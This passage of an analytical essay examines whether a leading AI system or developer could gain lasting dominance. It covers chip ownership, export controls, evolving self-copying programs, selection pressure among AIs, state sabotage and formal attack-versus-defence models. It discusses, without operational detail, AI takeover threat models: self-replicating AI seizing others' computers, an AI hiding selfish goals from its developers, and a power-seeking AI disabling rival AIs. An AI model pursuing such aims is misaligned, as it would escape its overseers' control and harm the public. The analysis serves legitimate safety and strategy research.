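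How easily a discovery spreads also depends on what kind of idea it is. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports Pachocki's observation that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and he thinks AI researchers could start finding many of them as soon as 2027. A simple idea that others have overlooked gives its discoverer a real lead, but one departing employee could end that lead by explaining the idea to a competitor. It would be much harder for an employee to pass on ten thousand small adjustments found by AI copies and scattered through a private codebase. Hanson expected progress through many small discoveries to keep competitors close, because he assumed that most of them would leak. If one company's AI systems make those discoveries and no human knows more than a few of them, the same kind of progress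 could help the leader stay ahead.

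## Whether the computing environment is neutral

A leader that keeps its discoveries secret still has to run its systems on somebody's chips, next to other people's programs. The singleton forecast assumes that this computing environment is neutral, meaning passive, impartial and uncontested. If so, the most capable system should also grow the fastest.

### Chips for anyone who can pay

The market for computing power gives this assumption some support. A chip does the same arithmetic for whoever rents it, and one type can often replace another. Researchers count different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each can do about 2.3 times as many basic operations as an H100.

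Developers can grow very quickly without owning chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and it rented nearly all of it. These are the median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power used, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
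| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI laboratory | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The figures are uncertain (DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million), but the pattern of ownership is clear. Google rents chips to Anthropic although the two compete, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to both companies. The five developers together used about 6 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so there was also plenty left to rent.

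The other argument for neutrality is that a capable enough system could get around local obstacles. It could switch suppliers if one refused to serve it, or write more efficient software if chips were scarce. If it got ten times as much work out of every chip, paying a supplier 20% more would make little difference. The singleton forecast therefore only requires the environment to be roughly neutral.

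Getting more work from each chip helps when obstacles raise the price of computing power, but not when they cut off the supply. A system might eventually become clever enough to get chips that nobody wants to give it, but it would need chips to reach that point.

### Programs that change their surroundings

The biologist Thomas Ray found that a computing environment stops being passive once programs can copy themselves, because their success changes it. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for 60,000 instructions. Ray put in one hand-written program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. The program and its copies took turns using the processor. The simulator made occasional errors, so some copies differed from the original, and the variants that left the most copies became the most common.

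Tierra let each program write only to its own block of memory, but programs could run their neighbours' code. When a program needed to jump to another set of instructions, it gave a short pattern, and the computer searched outwards for the nearest match, even if that was inside another program. Much shorter programs soon appeared that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. Ray called them parasites. Programs immune to the parasites came next, then programs that exploited the parasites, and then others that cooperated or cheated.

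Ray wrote the first self-copying program, but the parasites evolved from it. They could evolve because the rules let programs run one another's code, and they could thrive because the original program had become common enough to live off. Distillation is a commercial equivalent, since followers can train their models on a leader's answers only because the leader sells them so widely.

The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started without a program designed to copy itself. Its simulated "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each round, the simulation joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and then separated the halves. Programs could overwrite their own code and their partner's, so both often changed. Nothing rewarded a program for copying itself, but self-copying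 programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs.

Hardly any of these copiers were there from the start. When the researchers stopped the simulation after 128 rounds, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000 runs. When they added a working copier by hand, it took over in 22% of runs in the same time.

Whether self-copying programs emerged depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, they took over in almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, none appeared even after billions of executions. SUBLEQ did allow copying, since a hand-written copier spread quickly. But the shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which was probably too long to arise by chance.

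The layout of the soup also affected how quickly a copier took over. The time needed rose with the logarithm of the number of programs if any two could meet, but with the square root on a grid where programs met only their near neighbours. For 131,072 programs, that means about 17 rounds versus about 362, ignoring constant factors. The grid also made it easier for rival copiers to coexist.

Some of the same researchers later corrected part of this account. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a better test for copiers and found that the first one appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took 29 million, but drawing programs in which about half the bytes were instructions took 450,000. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a copier, but it is what lets a copier spread. When the researchers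 stopped programs from combining pieces of copied code beyond a certain limit, copiers still appeared but didn't take over.

For a takeoff, how self-copying programs spread matters more than how they originate, since people can already write them. The experiments consistently show that the same kind of program can fill one environment and fail to spread in another. None of these programs was intelligent, so the differences came from the rules of the environment.

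Real computers are much less hospitable. Ray used a simulated machine partly because he feared creating viruses that nobody could get rid of, and partly because ordinary machine code is brittle. Almost any random change breaks the program, so random evolution would be hopelessly slow. But AI agents can edit programs deliberately and test the results, as those in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did, so brittleness is a weaker obstacle for them than for Tierra's programs.

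### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that AI systems will evolve even if they never copy themselves. Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and expand or imitate the ones that sell.

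Hendrycks expects this to favour selfish systems, meaning systems that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He imagines one company that tells its AI agent not to break the law and another that tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options. It may seldom use them, but it will do better whenever breaking the law is profitable and safe.

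The mathematics comes from the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exact, it reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is how many copies a system leaves, and a bar means an average. Suppose that half of all agents are law-abiding and grow in number by 10% a month, while the other half break the law when it is safe and grow by 20%. Let z be 1 for the lawbreakers and 0 for the rest. The covariance is then 0.025 and the average of w is 1.15, so the lawbreakers' share rises by about 2.2 percentage points in the first month. It reaches 74% after a year and 89% after two.

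In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify why some variants spread. If companies delete every agent they catch breaking the law, w is lower for lawbreakers, and the same equation predicts that they will disappear.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domestic animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of offspring, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people decide which dogs reproduce. Similarly, GPT-5 didn't evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. They add that AI developers borrow freely from one another and often redesign systems in large steps, whereas blind evolution mostly works by small changes within separate lines of descent.

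Competition needn't make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and governments regulate them. Nuclear power has become safer too. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has so many uses and its developers don't fully understand how it works. But breeders produced tame animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, although they occasionally produced poisonous crops too.

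They also consider an AI that is already selfish and hides it from the people selecting it. They reply that this assumes the selfishness that natural selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair criticism of Hendrycks's argument, but it offers little reassurance, because an AI might acquire selfish goals in training for reasons other than natural selection and then keep them by hiding them.

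Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that it would be a grave danger if AI systems "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about who controls the copying. A developer has almost complete control over the copying of a model that runs only on machines the developer owns or rents. Models with downloadable weights are copied and modified by thousands of people who don't all want the same traits. These models may be more like house cats, which Boudry and Friederich consider only half domesticated because most cats choose their own mates.

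Selection requires several competing AI systems, and Hendrycks expects many because they can work in parallel, specialise and make better decisions as a group. His opponents' view does not weaken the singleton forecast, because a company that can breed AI systems for obedience has a better chance of keeping a million copies under one command.

### Who owns the computing power

A neutral computing environment would give every holder the same access on the same terms. Whether holders get such access depends on the owners of the computing hardware, and there are few of them. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that in May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%.

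Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter of the world total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share had been falling.

The two estimates of China's share measure different things, so it didn't necessarily fall from 15% to 5%. The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting smuggled chips probably wouldn't raise China's share much. One estimate is that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would add roughly a tenth to the million or so H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own.

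So far, owners of computing power have mostly sold it to anyone with money, but they could stop. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its AI laboratory used about 1.6 million. If Google decided that winning the AI race was worth more than its other uses for the chips, the laboratory could triple its computing power without buying any more. Anthropic would also lose one of its two main suppliers. Google would lose a lot of revenue and break contracts, so it is unlikely to do this while AI is an ordinary business. It would be more tempted if it expected the next few months of research to decide the race.

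A developer that rents all its computing power can be the most capable in the world and still lose to the owner of the chips it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently see this risk, since both are reportedly interested in owning more of their computing power.

### Governments that cut off access

Governments can override the market. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and official shipments paused after it tightened the rules on one of Nvidia's models. Chinese companies bought more from Huawei, which overtook Nvidia, at least nominally, as the country's main source of AI computing power. The restriction reduced China's supply of computing power and made it more independent.

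A government can also act against a leading AI company in its own country. According to Segal, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, even though the American military was using Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran.

The clearest case came on 12 June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its newest models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers that day but kept its other models running. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping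 US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The government was apparently worried that someone had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards against use in hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and disagreed with the order. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The suspension ended on 30 June, according to *The Next Ecology*, an essay about self-copying AI.

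Eighteen days is only about a tenth of a six-month lead, and Anthropic's American staff could presumably keep using the models for research. The order matters more as a precedent. It took effect within hours, and Anthropic's technical ability didn't help the company. The order also applied to one developer's best models while competitors kept selling theirs, so in this case the environment favoured the followers.

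A government could just as easily favour the leader, by giving it first claim on chips and electricity or by suspending its rivals' models. Companies can also put pressure on states. Segal points out that they could, for example, cut weaker countries off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes. A country that rents all its AI from abroad could lose access to it as quickly as Anthropic's customers did.

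### Competition for the same machines

Competition for computing power may also increase. According to Epoch AI, the top developers' use has been growing faster than the world's supply, and their share may become much larger within a few years. They used about 30% at the end of 2025. If their use tripled every year while the supply doubled, they would need all of it in about three years. After that, a developer could increase its use faster than the supply grew only by taking chips from another. A leader that earned more from each chip could then outbid its rivals and pull further ahead, unless the chips' owners favored their own laboratories.

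Some competitors might take computing power without paying for it. Suppose a small AI model is good at breaking into badly secured computers and copying itself, but ordinary at everything else. The number of computers is limited, so a variant that replaces its competitors' programs with copies of itself will outgrow one that leaves them alone. Each computer it takes also gives it more resources for attack and leaves its victims with fewer for defence. On this argument, a mediocre system could overrun more intelligent ones. The multipolar period would then end as fast as the system could copy itself, even if its intelligence grew slowly.

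Whether such a system spreads depends on how fast people remove it. If the number of copies doubles every d days and defenders remove half of them every h days, then after t days there are

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/d − t/h)

copies. The number grows if d is smaller than h and shrinks if it is larger. Here is what happens to 1,000 copies that double every 10 days:

| Defenders' speed | Result | Copies after 70 days |
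|---|---|---|
| No removal | Doubles every 10 days | 128,000 |
| Half removed every 14 days | Doubles every 35 days | 4,000 |
| Half removed every 7 days | Halves about every 23 days | 125 |

Doubling the speed of defence turns steady growth into decline even if the attacker doesn't change, so the obvious reply to the argument for the mediocre system is that defenders use AI too. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, the copies in the last row still die out, and do so sooner. But if AI speeds up only the copying, so that the number of copies would double every 5 days without removals, and defenders still take 7 days to remove half, the number doubles every 17.5 days after removals.

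Defenders have some advantages. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that people who protect computer systems use such models every day to find and fix flaws. Defenders can also rent the best models, while a program spreading across other people's machines would probably use downloadable weights and so be some months behind. The June suspension briefly removed part of this advantage, which frustrated security companies (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

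The defence will also be uneven. *The Next Ecology* suggests that large corporations may cope fairly well, because they can afford the best models and big security teams. Much of the internet depends on small software projects, which can't afford either.

The attacker's main problem is hardware. *The Next Ecology* puts the cost of a cluster that can run a frontier model at around a million dollars, so few badly defended systems could run one. A smaller model could run in more places, but those places contain little of the world's AI computing power. Even if a program captured a tenth of the AI chips not held by the five biggest owners, it would control about 580,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than SpaceX's laboratory used at the end of 2025. These chips would be scattered over many networks, and training a large model requires very fast connections between chips. The program could do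 enormous damage and still be badly placed to win a race in AI research.

Even if one program's copies took over most computers, they would belong to one lineage but not necessarily to one holder. Copies on different machines would change in different ways, and a variant that attacked its relatives would have an advantage over one that spared them. Tierra began with a single program and ended up with hosts, parasites and cheats. The copies would become a singleton only if they could coordinate and stop defectors, and being good at seizing computers would not by itself give them that ability.

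Unlimited copying would more likely produce the opposite of a singleton. Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018) calls this a replicator world, in which every agent at the top level cares only about reproducing. Such agents multiply until they have just enough resources to survive. Research uses resources now and brings benefits later, so an agent that does research loses to one that makes another copy instead. The essay concludes that technological progress would nearly stop and that governments and trade between these agents would be impossible.

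This goes too far in one respect. Even in a replicator world, research could be worthwhile if it soon reduced the resources needed for copying, and animals that have evolved to reproduce do cooperate when both sides gain. But the essay is right that intense competition leaves less for slow, resource-intensive projects. An AI that has to defend its machines every day can't use all of them to design its successor, and neither can a company.

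### Sabotage between states

States may contest a leader's computing power more seriously than any self-copying program would. In 2025 Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to become dominant through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and possibly going as far as bombing its data centres. Since every major power would expect this, none would make the attempt. The three argued that the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

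If they are right, a follower doesn't need to match the leader to restrain it. A country with a small share of the world's chips can still damage a data centre. Repeated damage could also wear down a large lead. Suppose a project is six months ahead and sabotage destroys two of every three months' work. Every three months, it makes one month of progress while its undamaged rival makes three, so the lead disappears in nine months.

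But the rivals have to notice the takeoff in time. They can find data centres easily, but may see no sign of a sudden improvement in algorithms inside a company. If the last stage of a takeoff takes three months, as in Bostrom's example, they have only that long to discover what is happening, agree on a response and carry it out. They may also be unsure which project to attack, since a project about to produce superintelligence can look much like one training an ordinary office assistant.

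Sabotage may also work poorly against a lead that consists mainly of ideas. The leader can keep copies of its weights and code in several places, so if one site were destroyed it would lose chips and time but not knowledge. Sabotage becomes harder still as training needs fewer chips, because the roughly 30,000 chips that could have trained most of Anthropic's 2026 models are easier to hide or protect than several million. But the research behind those models takes far more chips, so a leader that had to hide would probably also have to slow down.

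The threat of sabotage can also backfire. A state that expects an attack has a reason to move its project underground and finish before anyone notices, and its rivals have a reason to strike early on weak evidence. The leader can use sabotage too, and better AI may improve both its attacks and its defenses. If its hackers can stop everyone else's training runs while its own continue, a contested environment will widen its lead.

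## When a lead becomes lasting control

Sabotage can restrain a leader only until the leader finds a way to stop it. The leader might disable its rivals or grow until nothing they did mattered much. Researchers have built formal models of both routes.

### Attack, lag and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled the first route in a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem. They ask how likely one AI is to become dominant if at least one power-seeking AI with general human-level abilities exists. In their model, takeoff ends as soon as an AI acts on its own and can plan an attack or a defence, which may be before it is superintelligent.

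The simplest version has two AIs. When the leader finishes takeoff, it prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower. When the follower finishes, it prepares a defence that would stop the attack. Let T be the length of takeoff, L the follower's lag, A the time needed to prepare the attack and D the time needed to prepare the defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at T + A and the defence is ready at L + T + D. The leader becomes the only holder if

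T + A < L + T + D,

which simplifies to A < L + D.

The length of takeoff doesn't affect whether the follower can prepare a defence before the leader attacks, because it delays both AIs equally. Suppose the follower is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If takeoff lasts 100 days, the leader attacks on day 130, but the follower's defence isn't ready until day 135. If takeoff lasts 10 days, those dates become day 40 and day 45. The follower loses in both cases, even though a defence is quicker to prepare than an attack. To survive, it would have to prepare its defence in less than 15 days.

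Speed still matters, because AIs that emerge from a faster takeoff may also attack and defend faster. If an attack takes three days and a defence two, but the follower is still 15 days behind, the leader wins by 14 days instead of five. Slowing both sides down helps the follower. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, an attack takes 100 units of time, a defence 50 and the lag is 51, so the leader just wins. If a shortage of computing power makes attack and defence both take 50% longer while the lag stays at 51, the defence is ready after 126 units, before the attack is complete at 150.

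The cancellation also requires both takeoffs to last equally long. If the follower had learned enough from the leader to complete takeoff in 90 days instead of 100, its defence would be ready on day 125, before the attack. A follower could also be slower, for instance because its developer took more care to make it safe.

Bostrom expected a late acceleration to help the frontrunner by widening its lead in capability. Acceleration makes no difference in this scenario, because any attack on an undefended AI succeeds, however close the two AIs are in capability.

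Nobody knows how long an attack or a defence would take, but rough beliefs about which of the three times is longest are enough for a lower bound on the chance of a single winner. The leader is certain to win if either the lag or the defence time is longer than the attack time by itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, expects attack and defence to take days, and thinks a defence takes about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

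| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence add up to more than attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag and defence add up to more than attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92. The figure could be higher, because the leader can also win in the last two rows, as it does in the example with 15, 20 and 30 days. But almost all of the 0.92 depends on assuming that the lag lasts months. In another of their examples, the average lag is 15 days, an attack takes about 30 days and a defence about three, and the chance of a single winner is only about 0.3%.

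Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think it fairly likely that defence takes longer than attack. Their evidence comes from computer security, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has 100 equally hard-to-find flaws and each side finds one, there is a 99% chance that the attacker's flaw is still open. If both sides can find all 100, the defender can close every one, provided it has time. Two rival AI developers would probably invest heavily in security, so the attacker's advantage may be smaller than in ordinary hacking.

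### Assumptions that favour the attacker

Most of the simple model's assumptions favour the leader. The leader knows that it is first, has only one opponent and attacks as soon as it can. The attack either fails completely or disables the follower for good, and the two can't make a deal. The assumption that a completed defence stops every later attack helps the follower, but real computer systems need constant repairs, so a leader that failed once could try again a month later.

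Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relax four of their assumptions. If the leader can choose whether to attack, its decision depends on how much it values a successful attack (V), a failed attack (F) and leaving the follower alone (N). An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success, p, is high enough:

p > (N − F) / (V − F).

Say the leader values victory at 100 and peace at 60. If failure is worth 50, it attacks whenever it has more than a 20% chance of success. If failure would bring retaliation that leaves it with nothing, it attacks only if that chance is above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless failure would be very bad for it. If the leader attacks, the follower loses everything unless it defends itself, so it has a reason to do so even if its chances are poor.

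Letting either AI attack or defend changes little. With the same 15-day lag, the follower's attack would come 45 days after the leader finished takeoff, and the leader could have a defence ready within 20 days. The follower also risks being disabled while it prepares.

Whether the AIs know who is ahead matters more. An AI that thinks it has only a 50% chance of being first has to worry that a stronger opponent is already preparing an attack, so defence becomes more attractive.

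More rivals have a similar effect. A leader with a 90% chance of beating each of five rivals would have only a 59% chance of beating all five, if the chances were independent (0.9⁵). It would also have to divide its effort among five attacks, and one of the rivals might attack first. Rivals with different designs have different flaws, which makes the leader's task harder. But if all five depended on the same cloud software, one flaw in it might disable them all.

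The model was built for AIs that fight through computer networks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think disempowering humanity would be more like a conventional war, which the model doesn't describe well. The winner in their model has eliminated its AI rivals, but it may still face governments with armies and the power to switch off electricity.

### A lead that pays for itself

A leader might gain control without attacking anyone if its wealth let it keep pulling ahead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, written for RAND, Sytsma (2026) models this possibility with two competing economies. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter strategically.

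The model tracks three gaps between the leader and the follower: x in the quality of their AI, z in how widely they use it, and h in the hardware they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. If x is 0, the two have equally good technology, and if x is 0.69, the leader's is twice as good. Once any initial head start has faded, and as long as there is enough hardware, the first two gaps change as follows:

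dx/dt = λ₁x + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ₂z.

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which each gap would change without the other. If λ₁ is −0.14, imitation halves the technology gap in about five years. β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, for example by providing data to learn from. ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, each gap would close on its own, but together they can still widen. This happens if

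βρ > λ₁λ₂.

With λ₁ and λ₂ both at −0.2, the right-hand side is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the leader's advantage fades. If both are 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the advantage grows. So a small lead can become permanent even if rivals copy the leader's technology and no AI improves itself.

The leader can't use more AI than its hardware can run. When it reaches that limit, the feedback has to pass through its income. A richer economy buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from using it and becomes richer still. If investment responds quickly, the lead can then grow when

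βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ),

where μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware and λ₃ is how a hardware gap changes by itself. If λ₁ and λ₃ are −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the lead grows as long as β is above 0.2. A shortage of chips can therefore protect a leader that has the money to build more of them.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameter values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. About 21% of the simulations converged towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. The other 28% were technically diverging, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

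A longer head start made the gap larger but had little effect on whether it closed. With fast investment, 46% of simulations reached a hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62% after a two-year one. In each case, about a fifth converged.

Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λ₁, which means a lead in technology widened by itself. In 80 of the others, the gap depended mainly on reinvestment in hardware, and in only two did it depend mainly on the feedback between technology and use.

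These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made about 62% of the draws self-reinforcing. Roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5% to 6% of the rest. If the range had stopped at 0.10, only a quarter of the draws would have been self-reinforcing. Sytsma presents the results as patterns, not forecasts, but a reader could easily mistake "about half" for an even chance of economic domination.

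The upper limit of 0.50 is also questionable. Sytsma derives it by assuming that automated research makes software progress about four times as fast, that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed doesn't spread to its rivals. The last assumption is one of the main things people disagree about.

There is also a mathematical problem, because the calculation gives a difference between two growth rates, but λ₁ multiplies the gap itself. If the leader simply grew faster by 0.5 a year, a gap of x = 0.5 would become 5.5 after ten years, and the leader's technology would be about 245 times as good. If λ₁ is 0.5, x grows to about 74 over the same ten years, even without wider use, and the leader's technology becomes more than 10³⁰ times as good. We can't learn much about real economies from simulations like that. Sytsma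 acknowledges that the gap would be very large but finite if catching up became easier as the gap widened.

The conditions for divergence are more useful than the percentages because they don't depend on the ranges. They are a reason to measure how much developers learn from the use of their AI and how much of the resulting income they spend on hardware.

### Whether a follower can still intervene

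Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Denial means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and making it harder to expand its hardware. Containment means using technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. This table shows how often the policies prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20, in simulations that would otherwise have reached one:

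| Policy | Self-reinforcing technology lead | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years if the technology lead was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it wasn't. Acting earlier helped, but even then strong denial prevented the gap in only about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

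Part of the difference between the columns comes from how the model represents the policies. Medium denial reduces λ₁ by 0.04, which can stop a weak self-reinforcing process but only lowers a strong one from, say, 0.40 to 0.36. The results might be very different if controls could shut down the leader's research. The right-hand column is also based on only about 80 simulations.

It is also unclear how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such controls. The follower would need allies, or a product that the leader couldn't replace. Sytsma's model leaves out alliances, so it can't show whether several followers together could impose controls that one couldn't impose alone.

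### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would lead to political or military control. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) goes further, treating economic growth as a possible route to a decisive strategic advantage. This route would require no aggression, since the leading country would only have to grow until it produced nearly everything.

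Davidson's argument starts from an economy in which AI and robots can do all the work. A country can then use its output to make more workers, which produce more output, so larger economies grow faster. In the simplest version, a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its initial output and k sets the pace. Set the world's initial output at 1 and k at 0.1. A country with 60% of the total then starts out growing by 6% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 4%. After 15 years the country produces about 86% of the total, and a year later 93%.

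A country has to start with more than half of world output for this to work. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. But AI might increase its share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

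Ending trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. Davidson considers a case in which everyone's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. The leader would keep its share of total output, and if output doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also avoid the sudden fall by reducing trade gradually.

Davidson takes the spread of technology more seriously. The United States might have the best AI, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, which would use it to build robots in Germany, and those robots would build more robots there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large,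 coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make such an effort, acting together against authoritarian states.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one of the people behind "AI 2027" argued that foreign engineers would still take products apart at human speed. If the leader made progress 100 times as fast as usual, a copy that took six months would be behind by 50 years of progress at the usual pace. Davidson replied that the engineers would have powerful AI too. He accepted that a six-month gap could be enormous during a software explosion, perhaps equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers who each think four times as fast. But he expected followers to get similar AI once software progress slowed, possibly with years of factory-building still to come.

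The argument seems to depend mainly on how long it takes to build the new economy compared with how far rivals lag in AI. A leader that can build most of that economy before its rivals get similar AI can refuse to trade with them and keep growing faster. If building takes much longer than the lag, rivals can join in while most of the growth is still ahead.

Companies with scarce skills could also slow the leader. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could reject a poor offer from the leading AI developer and wait six months for the next one. Davidson's opponent thought the leader could buy ASML, hack it or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep important knowledge on offline machines and in people's heads. He also thought rebuilding what ASML had built would take many months.

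A single company would have to grow much faster than a country to overtake the rest of the world. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion worth of factories and robots and nine months before its rivals have equally good AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. The company would have to double its capital every month to overtake that in time, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings.

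He estimated that soon after AI could do all human work, doubling would take about a year. At that rate, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. He later decided the calculation should start at the end of the software explosion, when better AI might make factories multiply much faster. That made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still expected the company to fail.

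Even a country that outgrew the rest might not stay ahead. Once it reached the limits of technology, it would stop growing and others could catch up. Davidson suggests it could use its temporary lead to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would be very hard to overtake. But it's unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of that energy.

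### From intelligence to power

A much larger economy doesn't necessarily give a country control over a nuclear power. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's. The United States still can't dominate either, because both can threaten to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

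Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is an important check on even the most technologically advanced states. Rodriguez, who interviewed them, adds in a summary that a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes, because a country with 300 nuclear warheads would still have 15 left.

Analysts disagree about how long deterrence would last. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large AI lead could allow one nuclear power to disarm another without suffering devastating retaliation. Lonergan, in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), sees a lot of hype about such effects, especially among people who work in AI. Davidson replied to Winter-Levy that a country with a massive economic lead would also have a massive technological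 one, which would probably let it eventually remove its rivals' ability to strike back.

That may be right, but "eventually" could be too late. The leader would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, build weapons that could destroy them, and trust a plan that it could never fully rehearse. Meanwhile, its rivals could add warheads or hide them better. In the attack model, this means a long attack time, and the leader might lose its AI advantage before it was ready to attack.

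Nuclear weapons are a weaker protection against other kinds of control. Winter-Levy accepts that deterrence doesn't rule out coercion. They also do little to stop a company from gaining control of its own government, or an AI from quietly disabling rival AIs. A leader's chances therefore depend on what it wants to control and how quickly its method works:

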